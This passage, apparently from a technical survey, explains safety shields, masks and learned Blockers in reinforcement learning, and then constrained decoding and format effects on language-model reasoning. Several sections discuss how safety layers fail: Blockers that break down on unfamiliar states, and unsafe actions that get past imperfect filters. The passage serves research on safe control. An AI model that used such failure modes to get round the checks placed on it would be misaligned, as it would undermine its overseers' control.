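With masking, the layer removes "drive on" before the robot chooses. The robot turns back or waits, and the software stores that action with its result. The robot never proposes a forbidden action, so it is never penalised for one. As with any mask, the robot learns nothing about the removed action.

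With replacement, the robot can choose any action, but if it chooses to drive on, the layer substitutes a safe action. The substitute may be a fixed fallback, such as turning back, or a random safe action, which Stolz and colleagues compared with their continuous masks.

Projection suits continuous commands, such as a speed. The layer finds the safe command closest to the proposed one:

$$a' = \underset{\hat a \,\in\, \text{safe}(s)}{\arg\min}\; \lVert \hat a - a \rVert$$

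If the fastest safe speed is 0.3 metres per second, the robot is limited to 0.3 whether it selects 0.5, 1 or 2.

After a replacement or projection, the executed action differs from the proposed one, and the software has to store one or both as training data. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists four options: storing the proposed action, storing the proposed action with a penalty, storing the executed action, or storing both the executed action and the proposed action with a penalty. In every case, the stored next state and reward (before any penalty) come from the executed action.

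### Crediting the wrong action

The choice of what to store determines what the robot learns about the stairs. Suppose turning back leads to a return of 5 and waiting to a return of 2, while driving on would lead to −100. The layer replaces driving on with turning back, and the penalty, if there is one, is 10. A robot that keeps its values in a table would learn these estimates for driving on.

| Method and stored action | Learned value of driving on |
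|---|---|
| Masking | Unchanged from its initial value |
| Replacement, proposed action | 5 |
| Replacement, proposed action with penalty | −5 |
| Replacement, executed action | Unchanged from its initial value |
| Replacement, both | −5 |

If the software stores the proposed action without a penalty, driving on gets the same value as turning back. This estimate is correct while the layer is in place, because proposing to drive on leads to a return of 5. Without the layer, the estimate is 105 too high, and a robot that breaks ties at random drives down the stairs half the time.

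Storing the executed action avoids this false credit, but the estimated value of driving on then stays at its initial value. Zero would be low enough here, but if both safe actions had negative values, driving on would have the highest value, as forbidden actions would for the masked taxi agent.

A penalty lets the robot learn to avoid driving on without ever falling. In this example, any penalty above zero is enough, because driving on then earns less than turning back. But the robot's estimate of the value of driving on doesn't reflect how bad a fall would be. A robot that had learned −5 instead of −100 would underestimate the danger of a slippery route along the top of the stairs.

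### Penalties in a flight test

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared these options on a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone that had to hover in place despite disturbances. The next table gives the percentage of steps on which the layer changed a trained agent's action. Replacement used random safe actions. Unlike the other three algorithms, PPO should learn only from actions that its current policy chose.

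| Algorithm | Replacement, proposed | Replacement, proposed with penalty | Replacement, executed | Projection, proposed | Projection, proposed with penalty | Projection, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 23 | 10 | 86 | 47 | 44 | 68 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 2 | 0 | 82 | 46 | 2 | 74 |
| TD3 | 12 | 13 | 7 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| SAC | 5 | 5 | 5 | 52 | 49 | 49 |
| DQN | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

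The layer prevented every safety violation in all 30 combinations, so a safety score would be the same for an agent that never needed correcting and one that needed it on 86% of steps.

Penalties gave the best rewards and the fewest interventions on average across the five algorithms. The improvement came mostly from PPO, and penalties made almost no difference to TD3 or SAC. Storing the executed action worked very badly with PPO, probably because the layer had chosen many of those actions and PPO treated them as its own policy's choices.

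Penalties don't always help. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only agent to find the best path received no penalties. It ranked three actions at each step, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one.

A low intervention rate suggests that an agent has learned some caution, but only in the states the layer allows it to reach. The benchmark did not test these agents with the layer off, but it included others that trained and flew without one. Of these, the discrete PPO agent had no violations after training and earned as much reward as the best protected PPO agent. The three agents with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96%. Unrestricted trial and error can therefore teach caution in a simulator, but it did not do so reliably here.

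### Human and learned blockers

For many tasks, nobody can write down the safety rules in advance, so Saunders and colleagues had a person watch the agent. The person replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over permanently.

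They tested this method on Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Blocker for that game worked at first, but later in training the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight, apparently because the agent had reached situations unlike those in the Blocker's training data.

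The experiments also tested whether penalties alone could prevent catastrophes. In a comparison group, a human blocked catastrophes early in training. After that, the agents could take any action but received large penalties for catastrophic ones. They learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the protected Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game. The rate was about once in 80 episodes. It fell to about once in 330 when they stopped further learning, and to zero when they also made the agent always take its most probable action. Continued training was evidently weakening what the agent had learned. Once an agent avoids an action, its new experience contains few examples of the penalty, and updates for other situations can make the action more probable again. In Pong, that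 probability varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

Collecting examples for human oversight takes longer when the agent attempts fewer catastrophes. The Pong Blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. A new agent attempted one every 166 observations, and the human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so collecting the examples took about four and a half hours. A trained agent attempted one about every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number would take 110 days.

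More recent methods for training robots also use human interventions as data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward for the robot's own behaviour, so the human's correction doesn't have to be close to optimal. Another method, HIL-SERL, stores the corrective actions both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience, so the robot can learn from them what to do instead.

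### Robots without their safety filter

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) tested what happens when the shield is removed. The robots move towards separate goals without hitting obstacles or each other. During training, a safety filter (the usual name for a shield in robotics) replaces the robots' commands with the nearest safe combination. The filter is impractical for large teams because it needs every robot's position and proposed command. With 20 robots, each calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available, while a trained policy needs 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

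Gadipudi and colleagues first trained robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), in which one network estimates the value of each action and another, the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimates. Without the filter, these robots collided in 98% of episodes. The researchers attribute this to "action aliasing", the same false credit that the delivery robot gave to driving on. Many unsafe commands led to the same safe movement, so the value network overestimated them. SAC also rewards the policy for randomness through an entropy bonus, and the filter let the policy spread its probability over unsafe commands without penalty, which may have made the problem worse.

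Another algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), learns only from executed actions, so it never has to estimate the value of an unsafe command. It estimates the values of the executed actions and then trains the policy to copy them, giving more weight to the ones that turned out better than expected.

IQL alone is not enough, though, because robots that train behind the filter never come close to a collision. Without the filter, they can drift into such a situation and have no experience of how to escape it. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore generated artificial states in which robots were heading towards each other, an obstacle or a wall. They used the filter to compute a safe command for each state and trained the policy to copy it. This taught the robots to get out of dangerous situations they had never been in.

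With this extra training, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. If the episodes are independent, the true collision rate is probably below about one in 600. Robots that could observe the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small mistakes don't add up over time when robots control their velocity directly. Let $h$ be the distance between a robot and an obstacle beyond a chosen safety margin. The filter allows $h$ to shrink at a rate of at most $\alpha h$, so a robot must slow down as it approaches. If the policy never exceeds this limit by more than $\bar\nu$, and the robot starts outside the margin, then at all times

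$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

For example, if $\alpha = 2$ per second and the excess is at most 0.1 metres per second, the robot never gets more than 5 centimetres inside the margin. The guarantee depends on the policy staying within this error in every state it reaches, so the artificial training states have to be similar to the situations robots meet in use. A policy trained with three robots worked without collisions in teams of up to eight, but not in the larger teams, which had up to 20 robots.

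### Whether the agent needs caution of its own

If the shield will always be there, the agent may not need to learn any of this. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training and deploying an agent with the same perfect filter doesn't reduce the best return it can achieve safely. The agent doesn't need to know that the filter exists. In the paper's experiments, filtered agents had no safety violations during training and by the end performed at least as well as unfiltered agents.

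This result is compatible with a 98% collision rate after the filter is removed, because the theorem applies to the policy and filter together. With the filter in place, proposing an unsafe action has the same value as proposing the safe action that replaces it. A delivery robot that always tried to drive down the stairs would count as optimal if the filter made it turn back instead and turning back was the best safe action.

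For the same reason, the filter used after training should match the one used during training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls this critical to its method, in which robots learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield did better than agents given one only afterwards, whose learned strategies could conflict with it.

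The theorem also assumes that the filter blocks every action that could eventually lead to failure and no others, that the environment's rules don't change, and that each training episode starts from a safe state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that in practice a verified layer may also block some safe actions, and that its guarantee holds only if its model covers the real system and its sensors are accurate enough. For example, if a sensor places the stairs a metre too far away, the layer can allow an action that makes the agent fall.

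The more often an agent proposes unsafe actions, the more of them will get past an imperfect blocking layer. Suppose the layer misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000, at random. In the quadrotor test, the continuous PPO agent that needed correction on 86% of steps would get an unsafe action through about once in 12,000 steps, and the one that needed correction on 10% about once in 100,000. Real errors may be less evenly spread, as the early Road Runner Blocker showed, so an agent that spends its time where the layer is weak could get unsafe actions through much more often.

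Learned caution can't replace the shield either. The Pong agent's caution came and went as training continued. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent in a grid world with lava and slippery floors learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Where a mistake would be irreversible, it makes sense to keep the shield and also train the agent to rarely need it. The penalties and the artificial near-collisions both provide this training without exposing anyone to the harm.

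## How constrained decoding changes a language model's choices

A token mask guarantees the form of a language model's output, even though the model was usually trained without it. But because the mask checks one token at a time rather than the whole text, it can lead the model to produce texts that it would almost never have written without the mask.

### From a grammar to a mask

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual way to enforce one. At each step, an incremental parser, which reads the text as it grows, returns every token the grammar allows next. The decoder masks all other tokens, rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones, and draws the next token from them.

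Suppose the output must be a JSON object with a single field, "age", that holds a whole number, and the model has written `{"age": 4`. A valid text could continue with another digit or a closing brace. The mask blocks everything else, including the token that ends the text. The model can end the text only after the closing brace, so any text it ends is valid.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a model writing JSON can produce one permitted opening brace after another until it runs out of tokens, without ever finishing the text.

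Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars that accept the same texts always give the same mask, but the grammars can differ greatly in speed. For texts made of the letters a and b in any order, one grammar needs a constant amount of work per token. With another, the parser's record of possible readings grows at each step in proportion to the square of the text's length.

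### When tokens and grammar symbols don't line up

A grammar uses symbols such as names, numbers and brackets, while a model writes in tokens. Their boundaries often differ, and one symbol can take several tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is writing the operator "bvand" and has produced "b" and "v" so far. The parser's state hasn't changed, because it moves only when a symbol is complete. A second component, the lexer, tracks progress within the symbol and has already narrowed the options to "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor".

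One token can also cover parts of two symbols. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) generate video game code piece by piece, and the token "({" crosses the boundary between two pieces. They use token healing, which lets the last token of a piece run over the boundary. The decoder then removes that token and requires the next one to start with the part that fit, "(", so the model can still choose "({" as a single token.

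Checking which tokens the grammar allows can be slow. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) write in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that existing methods either took more than a second per token or needed more than 30 minutes to prepare a lookup table. Their method prepares the table about 18 times faster.

### Masking and retrying give different answers

Suppose a shop uses a language model to record which product a customer complained about. The only valid answers are "None" and "The Classic", the name of the shop's one product. The model's first token is "The" with probability 0.9 and "None" with probability 0.1. After "None", it always stops. After "The", it usually completes a sentence like "The customer did not name a product", and it writes "The Classic" only 1% of the time.

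Both tokens could begin a valid answer, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. But after "The", the mask permits only "Classic", so the system records a complaint about the Classic 90% of the time.

The shop could instead let the model write freely, discard invalid answers and try again. A single attempt gives "The Classic" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "None" with probability 0.1, so it is valid with probability 0.109. The first valid answer is "The Classic" 0.009/0.109 ≈ 8% of the time.

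| Answer | One attempt without a mask | With a mask | Retrying until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Classic" | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| "None" | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Invalid | 89.1% | 0 | 0 |

For a single action, such as one move in Taxi, masking and retrying give the same probabilities. They differ here because the mask acts on each token, whereas retrying throws away the whole text. Retrying preserves the model's relative preferences among valid texts. To get the same result token by token, the decoder would need to know each token's future validity, $\Phi$. This is the probability that the unmasked model would go on to complete a valid text after that token. For each permitted token $x$,

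$$\text{masking: } q(x) \propto p(x) \qquad\qquad \text{retrying: } q(x) \propto p(x)\,\Phi(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's own probability. In the shop, $\Phi$ is 0.01 for "The" and 1 for "None", but masking treats both as 1. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that the two rules agree only when $\Phi$ is the same for every permitted token.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then used a mask to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. With the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model chose 0 as its first digit about half the time, and the mask then forced four more zeros.

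Nie and colleagues used total variation distance to compare masking with retrying on another model, Qwen3-8B. The distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 for sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON texts, and 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets, where the two distributions barely overlapped. The bracket result is extreme because the unmasked model had only about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string. When valid outputs are that unlikely, the model's preferences among them may not be worth preserving.

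### Why masking never lowers the chance of a permitted answer

Masking can distort the distribution badly without making the correct answer less likely than it was in a single unmasked attempt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this as follows. Let $F_t$ be the forbidden mass at step $t$. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by $1-F_t$, so the probability of a complete permitted answer $Y$ becomes

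$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{\prod_t (1-F_t)} \;\ge\; P(Y)$$

The denominator is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability of $Y$. The probability increases if the mask removes any token at any step in generating $Y$.

The same is true of greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. If the unmasked model would produce the correct answer, each token in that answer is already the most likely one at its step, so a mask that permits them all leaves the answer unchanged.

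The proof assumes that the model has finished reasoning before the mask applies, that the prompt and reasoning are the same with and without the mask, and that the mask permits the correct answer. The JSON template that accidentally blocked tool calls violated the last assumption. If the mask also applies to the reasoning, it could remove good or bad reasoning, and the proof doesn't establish which.

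The shop example satisfies the inequality. Masking raises "The Classic" from 0.9% to 90% but leaves "None" at 10%, because the mask removes no alternatives to its tokens. If "None" is correct, masking gives the right answer 10% of the time, compared with 92% for retrying. Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with one unmasked attempt, which in this example is invalid 89% of the time. Masking moves all of that 89% to "The Classic", while retrying divides it between the two valid answers in proportion to their original probabilities, making each 9.2 times as likely.

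Retrying multiplies the probability of every valid text by the same number, while masking gives the largest increases to texts where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens along the way. Masking is sometimes more accurate. If the customer had complained about the Classic, it would be right 90% of the time and retrying only 8%. Retrying is better when the model's own probabilities are a good guide to the truth.

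In the proof, an answer also counts as wrong if software can't extract it, even if its meaning is correct. That is reasonable for an automated system, but it hides a drawback of the mask. If the true answer is "The customer did not name a product" and the format doesn't allow it, the mask replaces it with a valid answer that is false. Without the mask, the software would at least have reported an error.

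### Learning from earlier samples

Retrying gives the right distribution but can be slow, averaging about nine attempts for the shop and ten million for the brackets. Nie and colleagues prove that calculating future validity exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets. No efficient method is known for problems this hard, so practical methods have to estimate future validity.

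Park, Wang and colleagues call the task of matching the retrying distribution grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that every permitted token has a future validity of 1, so its first text is an ordinary masked sample. It then works backwards through that text and updates its estimate at each position:

$$\hat\Phi(\text{text so far}) = \sum_x p(x)\,\hat\Phi(\text{text so far} + x)$$

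The algorithm counts forbidden tokens as 0 and still counts permitted tokens it hasn't tried yet as 1. When it generates the next text, it multiplies each token's probability by the new estimate.

In the shop, the first text is probably "The Classic". The algorithm finds that 99% of the probability after "The" was on forbidden tokens, so it lowers its estimate for "The" from 1 to 0.01. In the next text, the probability of "The" is 8%, the same as with retrying. The correction is this quick because the mask blocks tokens immediately after "The". In a larger grammar, the algorithm may have to try many beginnings before its estimates become useful.

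Park, Wang and colleagues prove that ASAp's estimates are never too low and converge to the true values. They tested ASAp with 2,000 samples from the model Mistral-7B on each of 36 problems. On one problem about combining names, 1,588 of the ASAp samples were correct, compared with 12 for ordinary masking. On another, which asked for a person's initials, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times, because ASAp converged slowly there and masking happened to favour the most likely output. The two methods solved almost the same set of problems, so ASAp mainly changed how often a correct program appeared.

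Other methods are designed to use less computation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) keeps most of a text when it finds an error and resumes from there, which somewhat distorts the distribution of outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes changes to a sample and accepts or rejects them. Its outputs are always valid, and their distribution gets closer to the target the longer the method runs.

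### Writing several texts at once

In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) generate several weighted texts in parallel under the mask. At every step, their algorithm multiplies each text's weight by $1-F_t$, the probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. This compensates for masking, which divides the probabilities of permitted tokens by the same number. The algorithm occasionally redraws the set of texts according to their weights, which tends to copy texts with high weights and drop those with low ones.

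Suppose the shop's system writes ten texts, nine starting with "The" and one with "None". At the next step, each of the nine gets a weight of 0.01, while "None" keeps a weight of 1. "None" then has 1/1.09 = 92% of the total weight, the same share as with retrying. But there is a 35% chance that no text in a batch of ten starts with "None", which leaves the algorithm without one to copy. Writing more texts lowers that risk but takes more computation.

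Loula and colleagues tested the method on writing data science code and database queries, inferring goals, and designing molecules. Small open models using it outperformed models more than eight times larger. Both the weights and checks too slow to include in a mask, such as running unfinished code on a test case, contributed to this improvement. Because of these checks, the system also benefited from information that the model didn't have.

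Dang and colleagues reduce the number of parallel texts by choosing better tokens from the start. Their mask blocks any token that leaves too little room to finish within the limit, which prevents endless braces. A second version also estimates future validity, using a hidden Markov model that they train to imitate the language model. This statistical model is much simpler than the language model, which makes the calculation feasible. For the shop, such an estimate would make "The" unlikely as the first token. In tests on function calls, keyword-based writing and database queries, the method needed significantly fewer parallel texts. The method handles only constraints that a finite automaton can express, which rules out brackets nested to unlimited depth.

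### Corrections that cost almost nothing

Nie and colleagues tried looking one token further ahead. In one test on balanced brackets, this reduced the distance from the retrying distribution by 14% and slowed generation by less than 1%. But it made the distortion worse on some JSON templates. An exact calculation reduced the distance for the brackets by 97%, though it is practical only for small or simple sets of valid texts.

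Özgü and colleagues instead estimate future validity from information already in the parser and lexer. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 texts from the unmasked model and record which are valid. They then train a small predictor on the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During decoding, the software adds the logarithm of the prediction to the token's logit.

Özgü and colleagues tested 14 grammars for small logic problems and measured the KL divergence from the retrying distribution. With a logistic regression as the predictor, the average divergence was 0.04, compared with 0.16 for ordinary masking. Each text took 2.5 seconds, compared with 3.0 for masking. ASAp took 16.6 seconds per text and had an average divergence of 0.35, but because it was so slow, they limited it to 100 samples per grammar, which gave it little time to converge.

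The predictor also did better than masking on three of four database queries. These tests measured how closely the outputs followed the model's own probabilities, so they don't show whether more of the outputs were correct. The method needs the unmasked model to produce some valid texts. For Nie and colleagues' brackets, 1,000 samples would almost certainly include no valid text.

### GrammarRL

All these corrections leave the language model unchanged. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write better texts under a particular grammar. This training requires example inputs but no correct answers.

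For each input, the model generates three texts with the mask applied. The software adds a fourth using beam search, which follows several likely texts in parallel and returns the most likely one. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each text without the mask, in two ways. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the text's tokens given the input, which penalises texts that are valid but unnatural. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the text, which penalises texts that leave out information. Training raises the probability of texts that score better than the others in their group.

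Both rewards matter. In finding names in news text, training an 8-billion-parameter model on the reverse reward alone lowered its score from 0.752 to 0.597.

Tuccio and colleagues tested the method with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into gloss (a written notation for sign language), classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names. Every method in the table uses the grammar. The first and last columns of scores show results from greedy decoding, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

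| Task | Model size | Original model | Original model with beam search | GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss translation | 1 billion | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.570 |
| Gloss translation | 3 billion | 0.628 | 0.663 | 0.686 |
| Gloss translation | 8 billion | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
| Classification | 1 billion | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| Classification | 3 billion | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Classification | 8 billion | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
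| Finding names | 1 billion | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
| Finding names | 3 billion | 0.681 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Finding names | 8 billion | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

GrammarRL scored an average of 9.8 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than greedy decoding with the original model. It also beat beam search on the first two tasks, but not at finding names. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the smaller differences could change with another training run. The original model had no training on these inputs, so some of the gain may come from training on the task rather than from adapting to the grammar.

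They also compared the 1-billion-parameter model with sequential Monte Carlo, using ten parallel texts and additional task-specific checks. On gloss translation, sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236, worse than greedy decoding with the original model (0.339) and much worse than GrammarRL (0.554). Reweighting texts doesn't guarantee better answers, particularly with few texts and imperfect checks.

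Training draws texts from the masked probabilities but updates the unmasked ones, as naive masking does. Tuccio and colleagues chose this because rescaling can make a valid text look likely even when the model had put most of its probability elsewhere. The scores within each group sum to zero, which should cancel much of the drift that naive masking can cause. Updating the unmasked probabilities could also teach the model to put less probability on forbidden tokens. But every experiment kept the grammar on during both training and testing, so the dependence gap is unknown.

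GrammarRL generates text no slower than greedy decoding, but it needs another round of reinforcement learning for each new grammar. Özgü and colleagues' predictor must also be retrained for each grammar, but this takes at most five minutes once the sample texts are ready.

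## Whether output constraints weaken a language model's reasoning

A language model does much of its reasoning by writing. It usually does better on hard problems if it works through intermediate steps before answering, a method known as chain of thought. A format that applies from the first token therefore constrains the reasoning as well as the answer. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much this harms reasoning and whether the mask causes the harm.

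### Unequal prompts

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. One of the largest losses came on a puzzle called Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, was right about 70% of the time in ordinary text and less than 10% in JSON.

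In November 2024 .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding software, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that the two conditions used different prompts. The prompt for ordinary text described the expected format. The JSON prompt instructed the model to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool, list any fields or mention JSON.

Kurt wrote a JSON prompt with a complete worked example. Using it, the same model reached 73% accuracy without a mask and 77% with one. The best result with an ordinary-text prompt was 68%, so the choice of prompt mattered more than the mask.

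A gain of four points is weak evidence that masking helps, because it amounts to only six answers on a 150-question test. Besides enforcing JSON, Kurt's mask also required the answer to be exactly four capital letters, which is useful information about the puzzle.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers extract an answer from the text. Kurt scored the same set of recorded answers from the original study in three ways. A strict search pattern marked 35% correct, a second language model 57%, and a more forgiving set of patterns 61%. The strict pattern rejects "The answer is AAA R", for instance, because of a space.

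In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, Castillo found that Google's Gemini scored 97% in ordinary text and 86% with constrained decoding on a task about tracking shuffled objects. But the schema (the template that lists the fields and their types) was in the model's settings and not in the prompt, so this comparison also changed two things at once. With the schema in the prompt as well, Castillo found that structured and ordinary answers were about equally good.

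### Formats with no room to reason

Some output formats limit what a model can work out, however good the prompt is. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves this for grammars that allow only a finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no".

Suppose a language model is asked whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to decide in a single token. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. A larger map makes the input longer, but the number of layers stays the same.

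The formal version uses a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Earlier work had shown that a transformer's choice of one token falls within TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A finite set of answers has a longest member, which limits the number of tokens, so the whole answer also stays within TC⁰. The one-way street problem is as hard as any in NL, a class that contains TC⁰. Unless the two classes are the same, which most complexity theorists doubt, no such transformer restricted to a finite set of answers can solve the problem for every map.

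Reasoning removes this limit because the model can read what it has already written. It could list the junctions the driver can reach from the start, then those reachable from there, and so on. Banerjee and colleagues show that if a grammar allows reasoning before the answer, then for any computer program, some transformer can run it by writing one token per step. A particular trained model might still reason badly, since the result only concerns what transformers could do.

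The limit in the proof also applies without a mask, when a model obeys a prompt to answer only "yes" or "no". The proof does not cover a JSON object with a free-text field for reasoning, because there is no finite list of such objects.

Their method, also called CRANE, lets the model reason freely until it writes an opening marker, "<<". The mask then turns on and forces a valid expression, and the model returns to free text after the closing marker, ">>". The test used arithmetic word problems with letters in place of numbers, so each answer was a formula. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

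| Method | Average of nine models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Tokens written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no mask | 27.0 | 27 | 26 |
| Direct answer with mask | 28.3 | 29 | 27 |
| Reasoning, no mask | 31.6 | 29 | 155 |
| CRANE | 36.7 | 38 | 159 |

Masking a direct answer did no harm on average. In the first two rows, the models lacked reasoning with or without the mask.

CRANE scored five points higher than unmasked reasoning, but the amount of writing doesn't explain this lead, since the models wrote about the same amount in both cases. CRANE's mask prevented many syntax errors and allowed only the variables that appeared in the problem, so some of the improvement comes from a check that the designers supplied.

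In a second test, the models translated English into formal logic. The ordinary grammar for this task already allowed reasoning inside comments, and all three models did better with that grammar than with unmasked reasoning. CRANE scored another three to seven points higher.

### The request and the mask

A format that leaves room for reasoning could still weaken it, either because the model has to handle the format as well as the problem or because the mask interferes with the model's wording. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated these two effects using ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX), each with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The models answered competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles in free text, then with a prompt that requested the format, and finally with the same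 prompt and a mask. Correct answers counted even if their format was invalid.

The next table shows the averages for the six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Condition | Correct answers (%) | Valid format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5 | – |
| Format requested, no mask | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| Format requested, with mask | 55.7 | 92.2 |

Better explanations of the format did not remove the loss. With the fullest prompt, which included the grammar and two examples, the request still lowered the score by 3.9 points and the mask lowered it by 1.6.

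The mask has a small effect on average but a larger one in some cases. On maths problems, asking the open models for JSON lowered their scores by about 7 points, and the mask lowered them by another 4. One possible reason is that mathematical notation uses many backslashes, which JSON accepts only in certain combinations.

The scoring also leaves out the mask's main benefit. A program that needs valid JSON can't use a correct answer in a broken format. If correctness and validity were independent, about 32% of the unmasked answers would be both correct and valid, compared with 51% of the masked ones, so that program would do much better with the mask despite the 1.6-point loss.

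The loss from the request seems related to length. Structured answers were shorter than free ones 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Models were most likely to lose a correct answer when the format made their text much shorter or much longer, and least likely when the length barely changed. This pattern was almost the same with and without the mask. It doesn't prove that length is the cause, because a model that handles a format poorly may also write unusually short or long answers.

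Sometimes a format made a model reason more. On the logic puzzles, Olmo 3.1 32B guessed in 16% of its free-text answers. A required reasoning field prevented this, and the model's score rose.

When Lee and colleagues asked for LaTeX, writing scores also fell, by 14 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 points for Qwen3-32B. A language model judged the writing, and its scores hardly changed when the researchers stripped out the LaTeX commands, so the text itself had become worse.

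Closed models mostly did better. When asked for a particular format, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano scored 5 points lower on average than in free text, but the three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored slightly higher. For Haiku and Grok, masking was available only in JSON, where it did not hurt their performance.

GPT-5.4-nano was the exception once the mask was on. It did fine in JSON, but its accuracy on maths problems fell from 89% to about 30% when the mask forced it to answer in XML. It wrote half as much as before and filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano scored 87% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce structured output mainly in JSON.

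The proof that masking never lowers the chance of a permitted answer doesn't apply here, because this mask covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Why two studies disagree about Haiku 4.5

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested a much more demanding JSON format and found much larger losses. Under its 1,774-character prompt, the model must restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, give a unit and a role for every known value, check each step and describe another way to verify the answer. The experiment masked no tokens, so any loss came from the request alone.

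In another prompt, Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table gives accuracy on 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition maths collection, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Heavy JSON | Detailed prose | Free reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5 | 80.7 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | – | 56.2 |

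Haiku lost 36 points, although Lee and colleagues had found no loss for it at all. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format | Reasoning and answer | Long nested form |
| Problems | All difficulty levels | Hardest level only |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Haiku's accuracy in free text | 91.8 | 88.7 |
| Haiku's accuracy in JSON, no mask | 92.9 | 52.5 |

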